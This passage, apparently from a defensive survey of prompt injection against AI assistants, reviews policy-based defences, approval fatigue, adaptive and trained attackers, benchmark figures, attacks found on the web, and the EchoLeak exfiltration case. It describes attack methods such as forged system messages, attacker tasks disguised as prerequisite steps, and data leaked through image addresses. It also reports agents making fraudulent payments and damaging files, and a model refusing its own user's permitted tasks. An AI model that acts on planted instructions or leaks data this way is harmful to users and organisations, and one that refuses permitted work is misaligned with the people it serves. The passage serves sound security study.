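Costa and colleagues also treat replies to the user as harmless, so their policies don't check them. The assistant may therefore tell the user that the accountant has a new address, accurately repeating a claim from a stranger's email. If the user then asks the assistant to send the report to that address, the address arrives as part of a trusted request. No label on the original email can prevent this boundary laundering, because the address comes back through the user.

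Some tasks can't have a fixed plan, because the user wants the assistant to do whatever a document says. Ma and colleagues give the example of a request to complete every task on a to-do list at a web address. Without a defence, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 83.3% of such cases, compared with 54.6% and 36.2% in two groups of tasks where the user had specified more. Defences that restrict tool calls kept attack success rates on these tasks to 11% or less, partly because two of them often allowed only tools that read data, which prevented the assistant from making changes for either the attacker or the user.

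Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as needing a plan that depends on what the agent reads, compared with 44% of its banking tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. The riskiest tasks for an agent that handles invoices may therefore be its main ones.

Someone also has to write the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues and Foerster and colleagues both ran CaMeL without any, so their results measure only its protection against added or altered steps. The changed address in the meeting notes would have worked in either setup. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many possible policies. A company faces the same choice, with real consequences. If it allows email only to known contacts, the assistant can't reply to a new customer. If it adds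 an exception for new customers, an attacker can pose as one. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes more generally that usable systems often relax their own guarantees, and that reviewers need to examine those exceptions.

### Asking the user

When a policy doesn't determine whether to allow an action, the application can ask the user. This works only if people read the question, and the evidence suggests they often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. More direct evidence comes from an Anthropic test described by Hyrax, a software blog, in which people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, while a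 classifier caught 89% of the same commands. The exact figures deserve some caution because the blog's account is second-hand and Anthropic was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned off approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made the command's effect clear.

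Better prompts help, though they leave many errors. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user had allowed only summary totals to go to an auditor, but a planted instruction led the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asked to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and filename all looked normal, and only the history of the file revealed the problem. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

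| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate was a 7.9-point reduction, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and each person made only 12 decisions. Someone who sees hundreds of harmless requests for every unsafe one would probably catch a smaller share of the unsafe ones.

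CaMeL and FIDES can ask the user only about calls that their policies can't settle. Because they record sources, the application can tell the user that a recipient's address came from the meeting notes and isn't in the contact list. The user's refusal has to cover the result, not just one command. *Let the Agent Do It?* examines what denial means when an agent can find another way to do the same thing. If the user refuses to send the March report to an unknown address, the application should also block the agent from sharing the file with that address through a link.

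## Defences under test and attacks in the wild

Most of the success rates reported for these defences come from tests against a fixed list of attacks, often written for older models. But someone who wants the March report can write another email if the first one fails, and if they know which detector the company uses, they can rewrite the email until it passes.

Let S be the attacks in a test and A all the texts an attacker could write. Since S is part of A,

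best success rate in S ≤ best success rate in A.

A fixed list of attacks can therefore show that a defence is weak, but a low attack success rate on that list doesn't show that the defence is strong. Attacks tailored to the defence can succeed far more often, as they did when Zhan and colleagues searched for marker spellings that defeat their own tokenizer repair. Developers widen this gap when they build a defence around the same public attacks they later test it on.

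In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design or search for the attack. Security researchers normally assume that attackers have this knowledge, because a defence that works only while its design is secret tends not to work for long.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve existing defences, choosing an attack to suit each one. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

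All their attacks work in a loop of proposing a text, scoring how well it worked, and building the next proposals on the best ones so far. The search attack uses a language model to suggest changes to earlier texts and keeps the most successful. The reinforcement learning attack trains the attacking model on what works. A third method uses the target's internal calculations to choose tokens, but the researchers found it unreliable and generally recommend the others. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

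| Defence | Kind | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting with delimiters | Added prompt text | Search | above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the tool output | Added prompt text | Search | above 95% |
| RPO | Added prompt text | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | Search | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
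| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detector | Search | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden second run | Search | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test instruction | Reinforcement learning | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the first two defences had allowed as few as 1% of attacks to succeed, and Meta-SecAlign had reported 2%.

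Many of the successful attack texts look unremarkable. One that got past the defence of repeating the user's request presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request doesn't help against this, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request. This is consistent with Fisher's finding that models follow planted instructions more readily when the instructions don't conflict with the user's task. Most attempts against StruQ imitated a system message. StruQ deletes forged markers from the data, but it can't remove an authoritative tone.

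The detectors had a similar problem, because a planted note about an office procedure doesn't look like an attack, and a detector strict enough to flag it would also flag a lot of ordinary mail. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Attacks on MELON show most clearly how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, since those calls must have come from the tool output. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time when given its design, because it could then produce text that has a different effect in each run.

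On a selected set of scenarios that both attempted, the human participants broke every scenario and the automated search broke 69%. A scenario counted as broken if anyone in the competition succeeded, so the 100% result means that each scenario had a working attack, but a single attacker might have needed a long time to find one.

The conditions also favored the attackers. When they attacked a detector, the search received its confidence score after every attempt, which a stranger sending email would rarely see. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power and did not measure how much each attack cost. The benchmarks differ between defences, so the table doesn't rank them. None of the twelve defences uses ordinary code to decide which actions may follow from untrusted text, as CaMeL and FIDES do, so the study is not evidence against those designs.

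### Attackers that train

Human testers are expensive, so much of the work in 2026 has gone into training models to replace them. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write injections and tested it against eight defences on 13 benchmarks. None of the defences both resisted the attacks and left the protected model fully useful in normal work.

Yet the same method failed against two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases, its success rate was 0% even with ten attempts at each case. An overlapping team then improved the attacker's training. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra, so the earlier failures were due to the weakness of the attack.

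The attacker had trained on one of the benchmark's three domains, and the overall figures include that domain. Against Terra, it succeeded in 58.3% of cases in that domain and still succeeded in 45.0% and 31.7% of cases in the other two. It also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, a newer model it had never trained against. Against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, its success rate started at 35.5% and rose to 82.3% after further training against that model. The attacker only needed to send text to the model and see what happened, which anyone can do with a model on public sale.

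Developers build such attackers too. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that the company trained through self-play to find weaknesses before release, partly because its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Such an attacker is a better test than a fixed list of attacks, but it may share its developer's blind spots, so a model that has learned to resist it still needs testing against attackers built by others.

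### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a defence misses 1% of malicious emails (p = 1%) and an attacker sends 100 (k = 100), the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, however, so the formula can be badly wrong. Several tests report success rates for both one attempt and many, so the formula can be checked against them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's rates on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical screen without extra safeguards. The coding row uses figures from Claude Opus 5's system card for the model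 without probes, against which the attacker succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios.

| Test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, AgentDyn | 18.3% | 10 | 87% | 45.0% |

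The formula is too pessimistic in every row. The likely reason is that p is an average over scenarios that differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose there are ten scenarios, and the attack works half the time in one of them and never in the other nine. The average for a single attempt is 5%, and the formula predicts success in 99% of scenarios after 100 attempts. The attacker actually breaks one scenario in ten, however long they continue. In general, if scenario i has its own probability p_i, the measured rate is the average of

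1 − (1 − p_i)^k

over all scenarios, and this can never exceed the value that the formula gives for the average p.

An attacker who learns from each failure, however, is more likely to succeed on later attempts than on earlier ones. The success rate for one attempt is therefore of limited use by itself, and a buyer should want to know the measured rate after many. Opus 4.6 would have looked very different to a reader who saw only the screen result than to one who saw only a coding test in which all 200 attempts failed.

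### What the developers report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection for models from several companies, which makes it more useful than a developer's figures for its own models alone. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these rates of success within 15 attempts:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
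|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. These two figures can be compared with each other, but not with the 45.0% for GPT-5.6-Terra on AgentDyn, which involved a different model, different tasks and an attacker trained against that model.

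Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its system card. In tests of coding and computer use without the extra safeguards of the finished products, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Those requests came from users, but the result may matter for role spoofing. Opus 5 had a low rate in the tests by Edelman and colleagues partly because it refused the same tasks even when its own user asked, and a model that refuses less has less of this accidental protection.

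OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The second figure matters more for an assistant that reads strangers' mail, and it implies failures in 2.87% of cases. This failure rate is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because Opus 5's figure gives the attacker 15 attempts and the two companies' tests contain different attacks.

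Gray Swan runs a public tracker that includes Google's newest models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the chance of a successful indirect injection across 15 attacks as 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Claude models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, at 94.3%. That gap is informative because the models took the same test, but Argon's 2.3% can't be reliably compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5 in Anthropic's card, which may use a different set of attacks. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions, though it also develops safety tests jointly with Nvidia.

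*FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, makes a stronger claim about Carbon, that its benchmark of long office tasks is the only one known to have recorded successful attacks on the model. Gray Swan's 2.5% contradicts this if both tested the same version. PromptArmor sells protection, so it has a reason to advertise attacks that others missed, but a model can also resist nearly all of one set of attacks and fail on another.

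A test result of zero successful attacks also needs careful interpretation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took Claude Opus 5's perfect browser result with auto mode as a sign that the problem might be solved for browsers. If the test's 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent meets, zero successes would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with success in up to 2.3% of scenarios. They aren't a random sample, and the result applies to Anthropic's product with its safeguards on. For a company that connects the bare model to its own browser tool, the higher rate that Anthropic measured without those safeguards is more relevant. The article also notes that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

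### Injections on the public web

To find out how often attackers attempt prompt injection outside the laboratory, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known patterns of injected text. The archive takes in 2–3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, and Google focused on static pages such as blogs, forums and comment sections and left social media for a later study.

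Most of the first matches were harmless examples quoted in research papers, blog posts and security articles. Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove these. According to SecurityWeek, the remaining matches included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site, text meant to raise a site's search ranking, helpful guidance for agents, and some malicious attacks.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's view that most of the pages came from individual authors who seemed to be experimenting or joking, and didn't use the advanced methods from recent research. Some pages contained commands that would try to delete every file on the computer of anyone using an AI assistant. Google thought its simple example injection was unlikely to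 work.

A 32% rise over three months suggests growing interest, but a relative figure doesn't show how common such pages are. The scan looked for known patterns, so, like any fixed list, it could have missed a well-written false statement or a planted task disguised as an office procedure. It also covered public pages, whereas the email assistant is more likely to encounter an attack in its own inbox.

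Two security vendors describe attackers seeking money. Forcepoint, whose report came out the same week as Google's, found planted text that targeted payments. Zscaler reported two campaigns, and in its tests 4 of 26 models made the fraudulent payment. Two models accepted a fake site as genuine, but only when they had no trusted reference to check it against. This is consistent with the case for keeping recipients and payment details in a list that strangers can't edit. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit when the threat looks serious. Zscaler's test shows that some models will complete a fraudulent payment, but neither report establishes how many real users have lost money.

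Microsoft found businesses trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories, which suggests that commercial use of these methods may be further along than criminal use.

### EchoLeak

In 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's data by sending one email. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Cross notes that the victim didn't have to click anything or even open the message.

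Copilot answers employees' questions from their emails, files and chats, so it also searches emails from strangers. The attacker's email read like advice to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and it got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions.

The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. The retriever then fetched the email along with internal company documents, and Copilot read them all in one context. In the email, the attacker had instructed Copilot to find the most sensitive information in that context and include it in a web address in its answer. If the address was for an image, the employee's browser would automatically try to load it, sending the address, including the stolen information, to the attacker's server.

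Two further protections should have prevented this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed links written in a less common way. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft service that could be made to fetch an outside address. The classifier, the link filter and the list of approved sites each had a gap that somebody who knew the design could find.

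The image served as the outgoing message, so Copilot didn't need a tool for sending mail. A developer applying Meta's Rule of Two might well have concluded that an assistant which only answers questions can't communicate with the outside world, and a policy that checks tool calls would have had no call to block. Anything that displays a model's answer can open a channel like this, so the code that displays the answer needs the same restrictions as the tools.

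Aim demonstrated the attack and reported the flaw privately. There is no public evidence that anyone used it to steal data. Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers before Aim published the details in June 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The company said the flaw had not affected any customers before the fix.
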